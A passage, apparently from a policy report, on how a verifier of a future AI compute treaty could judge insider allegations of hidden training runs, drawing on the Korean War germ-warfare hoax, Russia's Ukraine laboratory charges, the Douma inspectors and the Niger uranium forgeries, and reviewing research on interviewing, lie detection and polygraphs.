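It is less clear whether anyone planned the hoax from the start. Weathersby thinks that nervous Chinese officers sincerely blamed American planes for outbreaks of disease, and that Mao kept the campaign going after he learned they were wrong because it helped him at home and abroad. Leitenberg accepts that there may have been a real alarm for perhaps a week, but suspects that someone planned the campaign earlier, since China and North Korea had made similar charges in 1951. If Weathersby is right, an honest mistake became a planted report even though the original witnesses never changed their accounts, and a verifier who established that those officers were sincere would have learned very little about the people passing on their reports.

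The campaign produced its propaganda gain within weeks, and documents exposing it emerged only after 46 years. Stalin's successors decided that the campaign was hurting Soviet prestige, so they evidently thought the model's *L* was real, though Stalin, who suffered none of it, apparently did not.

### Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had complained for years about American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries. After it invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, it accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Zanders (2023) notes that Russia relied on documents supposedly recovered from captured laboratories.

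Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* sets out the four main points Russia made at a formal meeting of the treaty's members in September. Russia cited an American patent that it said could have military uses, and collections of germs in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with local diseases. It also cited a Turkish drone with equipment for spraying more than 20 litres of aerosol, and funding from a US Defense Department agency.

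The laboratories and the funding were real, but the United States and Ukraine replied that the programme paid for detecting and containing disease, with Ukrainian scientists in charge. UN disarmament officials repeatedly said that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Their statements were weaker than a finding of innocence, but Russia had the burden of proof, and a patent, a drone and a budget line don't prove that a weapon existed.

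Lentzos went through the statements and found that 42 states rejected the charge. Eight, including China and Iran, thought Russia had raised questions worth answering, but only Russia alleged a violation. Russia then asked the Security Council for a commission of inquiry with a deadline about four weeks away, and submitted a 310-page dossier containing the same information as before. On November 2 the Council rejected the request, with two states in favour, three against and ten abstaining.

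Russia did not get an investigation, and other aims fit its behaviour better. The commission it proposed, with no chair, no working method and 28 days to report, was not a serious way to get one. CSIS thinks the claims were meant to justify the invasion, and notes that they were most successful when American commentators such as Tucker Carlson repeated them. The campaign also took up other people's time at five Security Council meetings, a week of talks in Geneva and part of the treaty's review conference that winter. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* reports that Russian delegates at the conference showed a film featuring cardboard boxes with American aid stickers and a list of germ samples supposedly destroyed before filming. They also hinted that the conference might not reach agreement if the United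 States stopped engaging.

Russia made these accusations openly, so the accuser was certain to be identified. Its penalty was some embarrassment in Geneva and New York, when it was already under heavy sanctions over the war. It is hard to see how the threat of exposure could have deterred it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Several governments argued that one would have resolved the dispute, and the Federation of American Scientists agrees. Inspectors would have helped establish the facts, but a disinformation campaign targeted the inspectors who work under the chemical weapons treaty.

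### Douma and the dissenting inspectors

On April 7, 2018, a chemical attack killed at least 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the chemical weapons treaty, reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

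Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with how the organisation had reached that result. Ian Henderson wrote an engineering assessment arguing that the two gas cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. It appeared in May 2019 on the website of a group sceptical of the official account. Brendan Whelan, the main author of an early draft of the report, complained that the final version left out the opinion of German toxicologists. According to Whelan (2026), they had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says he was objecting to biased science, not disputing whether an attack had taken place.

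OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) replied that Henderson was never a member of the fact-finding team and had not seen its witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' work on the cylinders. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report, and he left about half a year before the final one, missing most of the analysis. The reply is stronger against Henderson than against Whelan, who had travelled to Germany to meet the toxicologists and knew what they had said, though he could not know what the team learned later. In 2023 a separate OPCW team blamed a Syrian air force helicopter, although OPCW (2023) notes that this team had no authority to make final findings that a state had broken the treaty.

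The OPCW handled Whelan badly. He wrote to the director-general in March 2019 and got no answer until June, when the reply reminded him of his secrecy agreement. An internal email told staff "to not engage with this person". In late 2025 an international employment tribunal ruled for him and awarded him 20,000 euros. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), which is very critical of both men, stresses that the ruling concerned disciplinary procedure, not the facts of Douma. Whelan's supporters have nevertheless presented it as proof that he was right.

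None of this shows that Russia recruited either inspector. It didn't need to, because two insiders with real credentials were already saying something it could use. But Al-Bab notes that on April 26, 2019, more than two weeks before Henderson's paper became public, Russia sent the OPCW a letter making very similar points about the cylinders. Somebody may have passed the paper to Moscow, or Russian spies may have stolen it, since the Dutch had caught four of them trying to break into the OPCW's wifi a year earlier. Russian engineers could also have made the same arguments from the same photographs. The OPCW's investigators found too little evidence to say that either inspector had given the paper to the website.

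The campaign's effect is hard to measure. Stewart, in *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*, argues that confusion about Syria's chemical attacks gave governments an excuse to do nothing, but concedes that Russia's veto in the Security Council might have blocked action anyway. In June 2018, when the campaign was well under way, states voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks.

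The facts may become clearer now that the Assad government has fallen. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that the new authorities have given the OPCW about 100,000 documents, and *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports the first destruction of munitions since 2014. These developments make it harder to believe that Assad had given up his chemical weapons, but they don't establish what happened in one building in Douma.

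An AI verifier should worry about how the dissenters were treated. Once a hostile government had taken up their cause, it was easy for their managers to ignore them and for outsiders to assume they were part of the campaign. If one of the verifier's own analysts someday objects that a report about the two halls left out contrary evidence, the accused state will probably quote her too, but she may still be right.

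### How AI competition changes the incentives

Delay is worth more in AI. A thousand H100 chips can reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about a month, so an inspection that froze an approved run of nearly that size for a month would roughly double its length. Inspectors could also take secrets from an AI developer more easily than from a missile factory, because a good training method may fit into a few sentences.

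An accused company is harder to clear of suspicion than a warehouse. At Djerf al Nadaf, inspectors could see a wall where Curveball had described a door. A data centre looks the same whatever its chips are computing, and the operator can change the work in minutes, so if inspectors find nothing, the accuser can still say that the company stopped in time. That can keep the company under suspicion, which is all that some people who plant false reports want.

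False reports about AI could also come from a wider range of sources. Germ-warfare charges come mostly from governments, but an AI company could gain customers or a few months' lead from a false report about a competitor. The company would have fewer resources than an intelligence service, though AI-made forgeries narrow that gap. It would also know what a convincing training log looks like.

Two provisions of the draft treaty would make planting false reports more attractive. One permits force as a last resort, so a planted report could even lead to the use of force against the accused country. The other would let the United States and China see everything the technical body receives, so either could plant a report, see what other evidence the body had, and adjust its next report accordingly.

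Suppose all this doubles *G* from 10 to 20. The break-even value of *d* then rises from 0.15 to 0.3. At *d* = 0.2, the planter's expected loss of 1 becomes an expected gain of 2.

A government that really believes uncontrolled AI could kill everyone has a reason not to plant false reports. It needs a verifier that people trust, and lying to that verifier would weaken its own protection and invite its rival to lie too. This would do little to restrain a government that had joined the treaty under pressure or hoped to win the race, and the verifier will not always know which kind of government it is dealing with.

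### Signs that suggest planting

Motive alone is a poor guide to whether an allegation is false. During the Cold War, the United States had the same reason to embarrass Moscow each time it alleged a germ-weapons violation. According to a summary from East Carolina University, the US was right that a weapons accident caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but probably wrong that the Soviets were using a toxin called "yellow rain". The signs below are more specific than motive, but each has an innocent explanation.

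| Sign | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The witness uses the same phrases as a government's press | The airmen's confessions | People repeat what they read |
| The accuser refuses neutral investigators | China and North Korea in 1952 | It may distrust them, or want to protect a source |
| Nobody can retest the evidence | The germ samples in the Russian film | Wars and cover-ups destroy real evidence too |
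| Rejected material comes back with nothing new | Russia's 310-page dossier | Honest people repeat themselves when nobody answers |
| The accuser asks for something that would not settle the question | The 28-day commission | It may be in a hurry, or bad at drafting |
| A government makes an insider's arguments before they are public | Russia's letter of April 2019 | Two experts can reach the same view from the same photographs |
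| The report arrives just when it helps a rival | The laboratory charges during the invasion of Ukraine | Insiders also speak up when a decision is near |

These signs tend to occur together, so the verifier should be careful about counting them as separate evidence. If a hostile government takes up a sincere engineer's case after she reports, its newspapers will repeat her phrases, its diplomats will quote her documents, and it will raise her case whenever that is convenient. All three signs would then result from the government's decision to use a report it had no part in. The verifier can learn more from what happened before the report: who first suggested that she contact the verifier, how she got the training logs, and whether anyone abroad already knew what was in them.

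## Checking who the insider is and what they could know

The verifier has to know who the engineer is and which parts of her story she witnessed herself before it can find out who encouraged her to come forward. It doesn't have to decide whether she looks honest, which people are bad at judging.

### Her job and what it let her see

Baker and colleagues suggest three identity checks, in case the inspected state sends impostors to the verifier's building. The verifier could look up each employee's publications and social media, and test whether they know what someone in that role should know. It could also compare the number of people who supposedly do the job with the number it normally takes.

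These checks also help with an engineer who comes forward on her own, though each has limits. Publications can help confirm that someone is a researcher, but most people who run data centres don't publish, and an intelligence service can build a social media profile years in advance. Knowledge of the role is harder to fake, though an engineer from a rival company would have it too. The verifier may also have the state's own list of employees at the site. If the engineer isn't on it, either she is lying about her job or the state has left her off.

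The verifier can't simply call the insider's employer, but in a small field it can ask her former colleagues. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, counting graduate students, and that the few best groups know one another. A question about her alone could therefore soon get back to her employer. It would be safer to ask about several people at once, most of them unconnected to the case.

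The verifier needs to establish the engineer's exact post and the dates she held it, not only that she works for the company. Curveball had worked at the engineering centre he named, but not in the post or the years he claimed.

Baker and colleagues also list which employees would know about which violations. For a hidden run in a declared data centre, they name the researchers and engineers who work on it, the officials who order it, anyone who tampers with the monitoring, and the staff who manage the computing cluster. They add builders, suppliers, and maintenance and security staff only when the chips are undeclared. So if the engineer manages the cluster, she could plausibly know what is running in the two halls. If she maintains the cooling, she can say that the halls are hot and busy, but she must have some other reason to believe that the company is training a model.

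For each claim, the interviewer should write down whether the insider saw it, heard it from someone else or worked it out. Honest people blur these without noticing. "They're training a new model" could mean that the insider watched the job start, or that a friend in the research team told her about it at lunch. In the second case the friend is the source, and the verifier has to repeat its checks on the friend.

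The insider should also explain how she came to report, starting from when she first thought of it. It is normal for a friend to have encouraged her. It is more worrying if she met the friend two months ago and he also supplied the training logs, and she may not see why that is a concern.

The interviewer should record everything she asks for, with dates. Wanting asylum doesn't prove her claims true or false, but the dates will show if the training run she describes gets bigger every time her asylum case stalls. Having one team decide on her protection and another assess her claims would give her less reason to think a more dramatic story will get her family out sooner.

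Most insiders will never have reported anything before, so an insider's lack of past reports shouldn't count against her. The verifier can still ask whether she complained to a manager, a journalist or another government, and compare what she said then with what she says now. A dated complaint from before she had anything to gain is useful. A long record of accurate reports deserves less trust than it seems, because an intelligence service running a double agent can build such a record by feeding the verifier true but harmless information.

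### The interview

The interviewer starts by asking her to describe everything she remembers about the two halls, and doesn't interrupt. She would learn from specific questions at this stage what the verifier hopes to hear. An open account also helps an honest witness remember. In the cognitive interview, a method for improving recall, people go through an event in different orders and from different points of view. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) pooled 25 years of research and found that the method produced many more correct details and slightly more errors.

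Then the interviewer asks five specific questions, one for each claim in her allegation. They include some whose answers the verifier already knows and some about details that an outsider would not think to invent.

| Question | Claim it tests | What to make of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on site on the evening of March 3? | She works there | The verifier knows from the grid operator that the power failed. If she was on shift, she should remember it |
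| Which screen showed you what the chips were doing, and how did you log in? | Her job lets her see it | A cluster manager can describe both. If she was looking at a colleague's screen, the colleague is a better source |
| When a chip failed, what happened to the rest of the job? | The work is training | One failure often stops a training run, which restarts from its last saved copy. A service for customers usually carries on without the broken machine |
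| How many chips was the job using, and on which dates did you see it running? | It is over the limit | The verifier can do the sum itself. Two thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks |
| What did your managers tell you to say about those halls, and to whom? | Her employer is hiding it | An instruction to lie to inspectors suggests concealment. Ordinary secrecy doesn't, because companies keep lawful projects secret too |

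The question about failed chips is hard for an outsider to answer, especially if the interviewer then asks about one failure, how long it lasted and who was blamed. But companies publish accounts of their training runs, so a well-briefed fabricator could answer the general version.

A detailed answer is only limited evidence of honesty. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) reports that truth tellers typically give more details than liars, with a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, about 29% of liars still give more details than the average truth teller.

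The evidence is weaker for the related idea that true stories contain more complications, such as a lost badge or a job that crashed. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) warns that researchers have so much freedom in coding statements that they can find effects that aren't there. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated two experiments in which people had detected lies better by judging only how detailed a statement was. With 549 participants, one result was replicated. In the other comparison, people who judged by detail alone were right 62.4% of the time, compared with 64.2% for people who used several cues.

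Curveball's account was full of detail too. The better reason to ask for details is that the verifier can go and check them.

The verifier's knowledge is most useful while the insider is unaware of it. In the interviewing method called strategic use of evidence, the interviewer takes a full account before gradually revealing the evidence. Suppose electricity records show that the two halls shut down for a week in August. The interviewer first establishes that the insider was at work that week, then asks what August was like, then mentions hearing about a shutdown, and shows her the records only at the end. An insider who was there will probably have brought up the shutdown already, while one who falsely claimed that the halls ran continuously will have to contradict the records or change the story.

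Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects*, tested the method on 78 members of the public in China. Each interviewed one person playing a suspect in a case about explosives at a railway station, and half the suspects were lying. A third of the interviewers had no training, and they judged correctly whether the suspect was lying 46.2% of the time. Another third received instructions and were right 61.5% of the time. The rest received instructions and also practised on two suspects simulated by a language model, and they were right 88.5% of the time. Only the difference between the untrained group and the group that had practised was statistically significant.

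Trained interviewers were hardly better at catching liars than untrained ones. The untrained group caught 9 of 13, and each trained group caught 10. But the untrained interviewers believed only 3 of the 13 suspects who were telling the truth, while those who had practised believed all 13. The second result is more encouraging for a verifier worried about turning away honest engineers, though 13 people is a very small group.

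Larger reviews also favour the method. In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), Oleszkiewicz and Watson found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually, but warned that small studies may have exaggerated the size of some effects. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022), Brennen and Magnussen judged the method the most promising of those that rely on human judgment. They added that innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too, so a contradiction should lead to more investigation rather than a verdict.

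All these trials used suspects who were denying something. A fabricator is making an accusation and wants to talk, so the method may work differently. It should still expose an invented story that conflicts with the records, but it won't catch a liar who has seen them.

A different interviewer should question her again some days later, without having heard what the first one thought of her. Comparing the two accounts for small discrepancies is a poor test. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) reports that liars deliberately repeat the same story, so inconsistency between interviews does not by itself indicate lying. Consistency and evasive answers became informative when interviewers made it hard to repeat a prepared story. The second interviewer should therefore ask about the same events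 in new ways, perhaps by having her sketch the route from the entrance to the two halls.

Asking the insider to tell the story backwards, which some researchers have recommended, probably isn't worth the trouble. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated the two experiments behind that advice. Truth tellers gave more detailed and plausible accounts than liars, but telling the story backwards did not widen the gap.

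### Whether she looks honest

After several hours together, the interviewer will have a feeling about whether the engineer is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

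If such judges assess a hundred liars and a hundred honest people, they will call 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest people liars. So when a judge calls someone a liar, the chance that the person is lying rises from 50% to about 55%, which doesn't help a verifier much.

An insider's circumstances could make the judgment worse. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are strongly motivated to be believed, as an engineer who has risked her job and perhaps her freedom would be. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. An engineer who struggles to explain cluster software through an interpreter may seem incompetent, and therefore dishonest.

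Experience doesn't help much in detecting lies. Li and colleagues cite research in which experienced investigators did only slightly better than the public. Seeing the person's face isn't important either. In Bond and DePaulo's comparison, people who watched video without sound did worse than people who read a transcript. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) partly supports this, as it found that the format of a statement made no significant difference to how well people judged it. It also found that people who knew the right cues were slightly better at recognising true statements, but no better at spotting lies.

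Software might eventually do better. The programs that Brennen and Magnussen reviewed in 2022 sorted true statements from false ones with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule the software. Today's language models may be more accurate, but a verifier would have to test them on insiders' reports before relying on them. Fabricators could also rehearse with the same models.

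Assessors should therefore give no weight to demeanour. If the interviewer thinks she became evasive when asked about the login, the interviewer should ask her more about it.

### Polygraphs

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated its accuracy from 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes. The council concluded that the test could tell lies about a specific incident from the truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who had not trained to beat it. The council thought these studies overstated the test's accuracy in real use.

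Supporters of the polygraph now claim an accuracy of 90% or more. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar disputed this in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). According to Brennen and Magnussen's summary, that review found that the evidence was still weak and that supporters consistently interpreted it too favourably.

The National Research Council gave an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If the examiners set it so that only 39 innocent people failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

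That example describes screening, where almost everybody is innocent, as when a verifier tests every employee who visits its building. False reports may be much more common among people who make allegations. If 50 of 100 insiders were lying, 40 of the liars and 8 of the honest insiders would fail the same test at the more sensitive setting, so five out of six people who failed would be liars.

The polygraph is probably less useful than this suggests, because the council assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph was. The council was also concerned that people can learn to control the responses the test measures, and that those who pose serious security threats have the strongest incentive and the resources to do so. An agent prepared by an intelligence service could therefore pass. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others already believe they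 are guilty, so an honest but frightened engineer could fail.

Some people confess during a polygraph test. But the National Research Council found no evidence that they confess more readily than people attached to a dummy machine they think is real. It also found essentially no evidence that the polygraph improves on the predictions of other methods.

Scher lists polygraphs as one way to verify research limits, while acknowledging that scientists have not established them as reliable for screening. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is right in principle, but officials are likely to remember that the engineer failed and forget how little it meant, so the verifier would probably do better without polygraphs. If it uses one anyway, a failed test should lead only to more questions, and a pass should not count in the engineer's favour.

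### Anonymous sources

The verifier can't confirm the employment of someone who won't give a name, but it can test her access. If the channel allows replies, it can ask, for example, about the power failure on March 3, or ask when the next planned shutdown is and see whether it happens. Correct answers would indicate that she, or someone helping her, knows the site from the inside. Each answer also narrows down who she could be, so the verifier should ask few questions and never send her to fetch anything.

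An insider who trusts a lawyer could show the lawyer her contract and have the lawyer confirm only that she works at the site. Baker and colleagues think existing tools for anonymous internet use, such as Tor, may be good enough for employees whom the state isn't watching closely.

The verifier loses little by not seeing the insider's face, because people read faces poorly. A bigger drawback is that one person can send three reports under three names. Until the verifier has some reason to think that different people wrote the reports, it should count them as one.

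### Sources held by another service

When another country's intelligence service holds the source, as Germany's did with Curveball, the verifier has to assess the service as well as the person. The verifier should ask to interview the source directly. If the service refuses, the verifier can ask for recordings in the original language and send questions, including some it already knows the answers to. It also needs a written statement of what the service has checked and what it has paid or promised the source.

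The service may have good reasons to refuse a meeting, since everyone who meets the source is another person who could expose her. If it does refuse, the verifier should treat her identity, access and motives as unchecked, however confident the service sounds. An agreement could require in advance that a state seeking an inspection based on its own source's claims let the verifier question that source or bring other evidence. The verifier would lose some true reports under that rule, but without it any state could obtain an inspection by describing a source who may not exist.

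### A real employee sent by a state

Identity checks won't catch a real employee whom a state has recruited. Her name, badge and job are genuine, and she can answer the questions about the power failure and the login because she works there. A rival state might send her to get the site searched, or the inspected state might send her to reassure the verifier or waste one of its inspections. If the inspected state is already sending employees to the verifier's building, it could coach one of them first.

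Her correct answers could wrongly lead the verifier to trust the rest of her story. They show that she works at the site and perhaps that she can see the cluster software, but they are not evidence of a secret training run. An honest engineer may be in the same position, because anyone can confirm the ordinary details of her work but her accusation rests on something only she saw.

Asking about the side effects of the alleged run may help, because a coach is less likely to have prepared the engineer for those questions. If a large share of the site's chips spent a month on a secret job, other teams probably had to wait for computing time, and managers may have postponed maintenance or moved people between shifts. The engineer should know about some of this. The verifier can then raise the same subjects with other employees during routine visits, without telling them why.

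## The Niger uranium forgeries and how inspectors exposed them

An engineer who brings documents gives the verifier something to test besides her word. But documents can also make a false story more convincing, as they did in the other notorious American mistake about Iraq's weapons. In 2001 and 2002 Italian intelligence told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq, and eventually put the amount at 500 tons a year. The story rested on forged papers. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq, finally got copies, its team leader saw within a couple of hours that they were wrong.

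### From Rome to Washington

The CIA circulated the first Italian report on October 15, 2001. Official American accounts do not name the foreign service behind it, but journalists have identified it as SISMI, Italy's military intelligence agency at the time. Another report followed in February 2002, with what was supposedly the verbatim text of a July 2000 agreement on yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. A last report, in March, repeated the figure of 500 tons a year.

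The February report's detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA. The report also fitted a real visit to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican in February 1999. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded, because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and the bureau thought Iraq was bound to be caught. One of its analysts asked whether the source could take a polygraph. The CIA's operations branch told a colleague that the source was "very credible", although it did not know how the Italians had got their information.

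The papers themselves arrived on October 9, 2002, when Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the Italian magazine Panorama, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome and asked it to authenticate them. She got them from Rocco Martino, a former Italian agent who wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. Burba also went to Niger, concluded that the papers were fake and never published her article.

It is still unclear who forged the documents. Martino told a British newspaper in 2004 that he had received them from Niger's embassy in Rome and was sorry to have passed on false intelligence. Some Italian journalists suspect that SISMI officers were involved, which the Italian government has denied. In 2003 The Independent reported a claim by Western intelligence officials that an underpaid African diplomat had sold the forgeries to the Italians for a few thousand dollars. The Senate Intelligence Committee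 did not look into the question because the FBI was already investigating, according to a footnote in its *Niger Conclusions*. The FBI had been asked to determine, among other things, whether the forgeries were part of a disinformation campaign.

Martino's price suggests he wanted money, but a middleman's motive doesn't explain why someone made the papers. The IAEA could show that the papers were false without knowing who made them or why.

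### What the IAEA did

On December 19, 2002, the State Department published a fact sheet accusing Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy uranium from Niger. Jacques Baute, the French nuclear scientist who led the IAEA's Iraq team, had asked for such information before, and on January 6 he asked for the evidence. The United States handed over copies on February 4, about four weeks after that request and almost seven after the accusation. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, Robert Kelley, the team's deputy for analysis, recalls a wait of several months, which would be right if he was counting from September 2002, when Britain first made the claim in public.

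The inspectors may have been lucky to get the papers at all, since no rule obliged the accuser to show them its evidence. According to the Office of the Vice President's April 2003 chronology, *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, the State Department's analysts wanted the IAEA to have the documents themselves. The CIA sent copies with a note that "the information" could be passed on, and the officials who received the note took this as permission to hand over the documents. Kelley says instead that someone at the State Department passed them on unofficially to undermine the CIA.

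Baute was travelling between New York, London and Moscow when the papers came. In an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, he said it was obvious the papers were wrong once he could sit down with them for a couple of hours. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, wrote in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute needed only a few Google searches.

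Before making its own accusation, the IAEA also compared the format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained this comparison in CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003). Outside experts agreed with the result. The agency also put the charge to the governments of Iraq and Niger, the broadcaster VOA reported, and Iraq suggested that the ambassador's 1999 trip might have started the story. On March 3 the IAEA told American officials that the papers were forgeries, and ElBaradei told the Security Council four days later. The agency took almost four weeks from delivery to reach a finding it could defend, although Baute had seen the problem within hours.

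The errors fall into two types.

| Type | Error | What someone needed to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday | A calendar |
| Content | An out-of-date legal provision as the authority for the sale | Niger's published laws |
| Content | Wrong titles for officials and government bodies | Official lists or news reports from the time |
| Content | The name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier | The same |
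| Form | Misspelled words | A careful reader of the original language |
| Form | Flawed letterheads | Genuine letters from the same offices |
| Form | Forged signatures | Genuine signatures of the same people |
| Form | Irregular stamps | Genuine stamps from the same offices |

Anyone with a library or an internet connection could have checked the documents' content. Testing the letterheads, signatures and stamps required genuine samples, which the IAEA had from its dealings with Niger. The United States presumably had some too, since it had an embassy there.

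Some of the content errors were already in the Italian reports. One report included the date wrongly given as a Wednesday, which an analyst could have caught by checking a calendar months before the papers reached Rome. The reports also put two lower-ranking officials in posts they did not hold. A State Department analyst who had recently been the second most senior diplomat at the US embassy in Niger read the reports and noticed nothing wrong with the names, because he would have had to look them up to catch the errors.

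### Why the Americans took so long

The State Department's intelligence bureau was suspicious almost at once. When the papers reached Washington in mid-October, its Iraq analyst told colleagues about a "funky" embassy stamp. Another document in the package struck him most. It described a military campaign against the major world powers, supposedly coordinated by Niger's embassy in Rome and involving both Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s. He thought this absurd, and the document's stamp matched the one on the uranium papers.

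The bureau offered copies at a meeting of several agencies on October 16. None of the four CIA representatives remembered taking one, but the CIA's inspector general later found a set in one of the agency's vaults. CIA officers in Rome had also seen the papers, but because the embassy was sending the papers to the State Department, they kept no copies.

The CIA's analysts believed they already had the text, in the Italian report from February, so they did not ask for the papers. This was a bad mistake, because if the report was based on the papers, examining them was the best way to find out whether it was true. The analysts also thought the uranium mattered little, because their case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied mainly on its purchases of aluminium tubes. That was a reason to give the papers low priority or to stop using the uranium claim, but the CIA did neither.

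On January 13, 2003, the State Department analyst wrote to colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA realised only then that its analysts had no copies. It got copies on January 16, sent them away for translation, and received the translations on February 7. By the CIA's own account, the translations did not reproduce mistakes in format and grammar that were key forensic clues.

Meanwhile, US officials kept citing the claim. On January 17 the CIA mentioned attempts to buy African uranium in a paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On January 28 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The previous October, Tenet, the CIA's director, had persuaded the White House to cut a similar line from another speech because the evidence was weak, but he did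 not read the January speech before Bush gave it. A CIA official and a White House official discussed the line, but both said they discussed only how to avoid exposing secret sources. They agreed to cite Britain because its claim was already public.

Baute thinks the papers got so far because people shaped their work to please superiors who wanted proof of a nuclear programme. Kelley agrees that officials learned what kind of news was welcome. The record also supports a more ordinary explanation, that busy people assumed someone else had looked. Two CIA analysts who read the papers in January noticed inconsistencies, but one said that forgery "was not jumping out at us". The errors were easier to see for someone asking whether the papers were fake. Baute recommends always considering that possibility, which the agencies could have done in October with almost no effort. The Silberman-Robb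 Commission called the delay a major failure.

### Confirmation that wasn't

Other evidence seemed to support the Italian reports, so checking the papers looked less urgent. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. In March 2003 Baute told American diplomats that the French had relied on the same papers and now seemed embarrassed. Alain Chouet, a former senior French intelligence officer, told an Italian newspaper in 2005 that his service had dismissed the story by mid-2002 and warned the CIA about Martino. If he is right, the warning does not seem to have reached the French diplomats.

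An attempt to test the story was also later counted as evidence for it. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to ask his contacts in Niger about uranium sales. He came back convinced that the story was unfounded. But a former prime minister had told him about an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which the former prime minister took to mean uranium. A year later American briefers told the IAEA that "two streams of reporting" pointed to an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium. These were the Italian reports and Wilson's trip. The trip was independent of the forged papers, but it added only one man's guess about a conversation in which, by Wilson's account, nobody had mentioned uranium.

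The US Navy heard in November 2002 that uranium for Iraq was stored in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer who looked inside saw bales of cotton, but could not tell without a radiation detector whether they hid anything. The Navy also had the phone number of a businessman who was willing to talk about the deal, but nobody called him. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still citing the warehouse in June 2003.

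France's mistake is an example of circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but share one origin. The two governments would have discovered it much earlier if they had compared documents as well as conclusions.

### The British claim

Britain never withdrew its September 2002 statement that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. It maintains that the forgeries are irrelevant. British officials say they had not seen the papers when they made the claim and relied on separate intelligence from a foreign government, which they had not shared with the CIA. They also claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium, not that it had bought any. In 2004, Robin Butler's inquiry found the claim well founded because everyone accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, several sources linked the visit to uranium, and uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports.

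Jack Straw, then foreign secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the service that owned the intelligence had briefed the IAEA shortly before ElBaradei's statement. An IAEA spokesman replied in 2004 that the agency had received no information that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged papers. The committee thought it odd that the government was still reviewing its other evidence eight months after publishing the claim, and said Britain should have expressed more doubt.

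Britain is right that a forged contract does not disprove an earlier attempt to buy. Still, a visit in 1999 is weak evidence for saying in 2003 that Iraq had "recently" sought uranium. The French had also believed they had good evidence until they looked at where it came from. Britain's other intelligence deserves little weight because nobody outside a few governments has seen it.

### The recall

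On March 11, the CIA accepted the IAEA's finding in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), but did not say whether it still believed that Iraq had sought uranium. In early April, about two weeks after the invasion began, it issued a recall notice that formally withdrew the three Italian reports and told users to stop relying on them. ElBaradei wrote in his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, that the exposure of the forgery had little impact.

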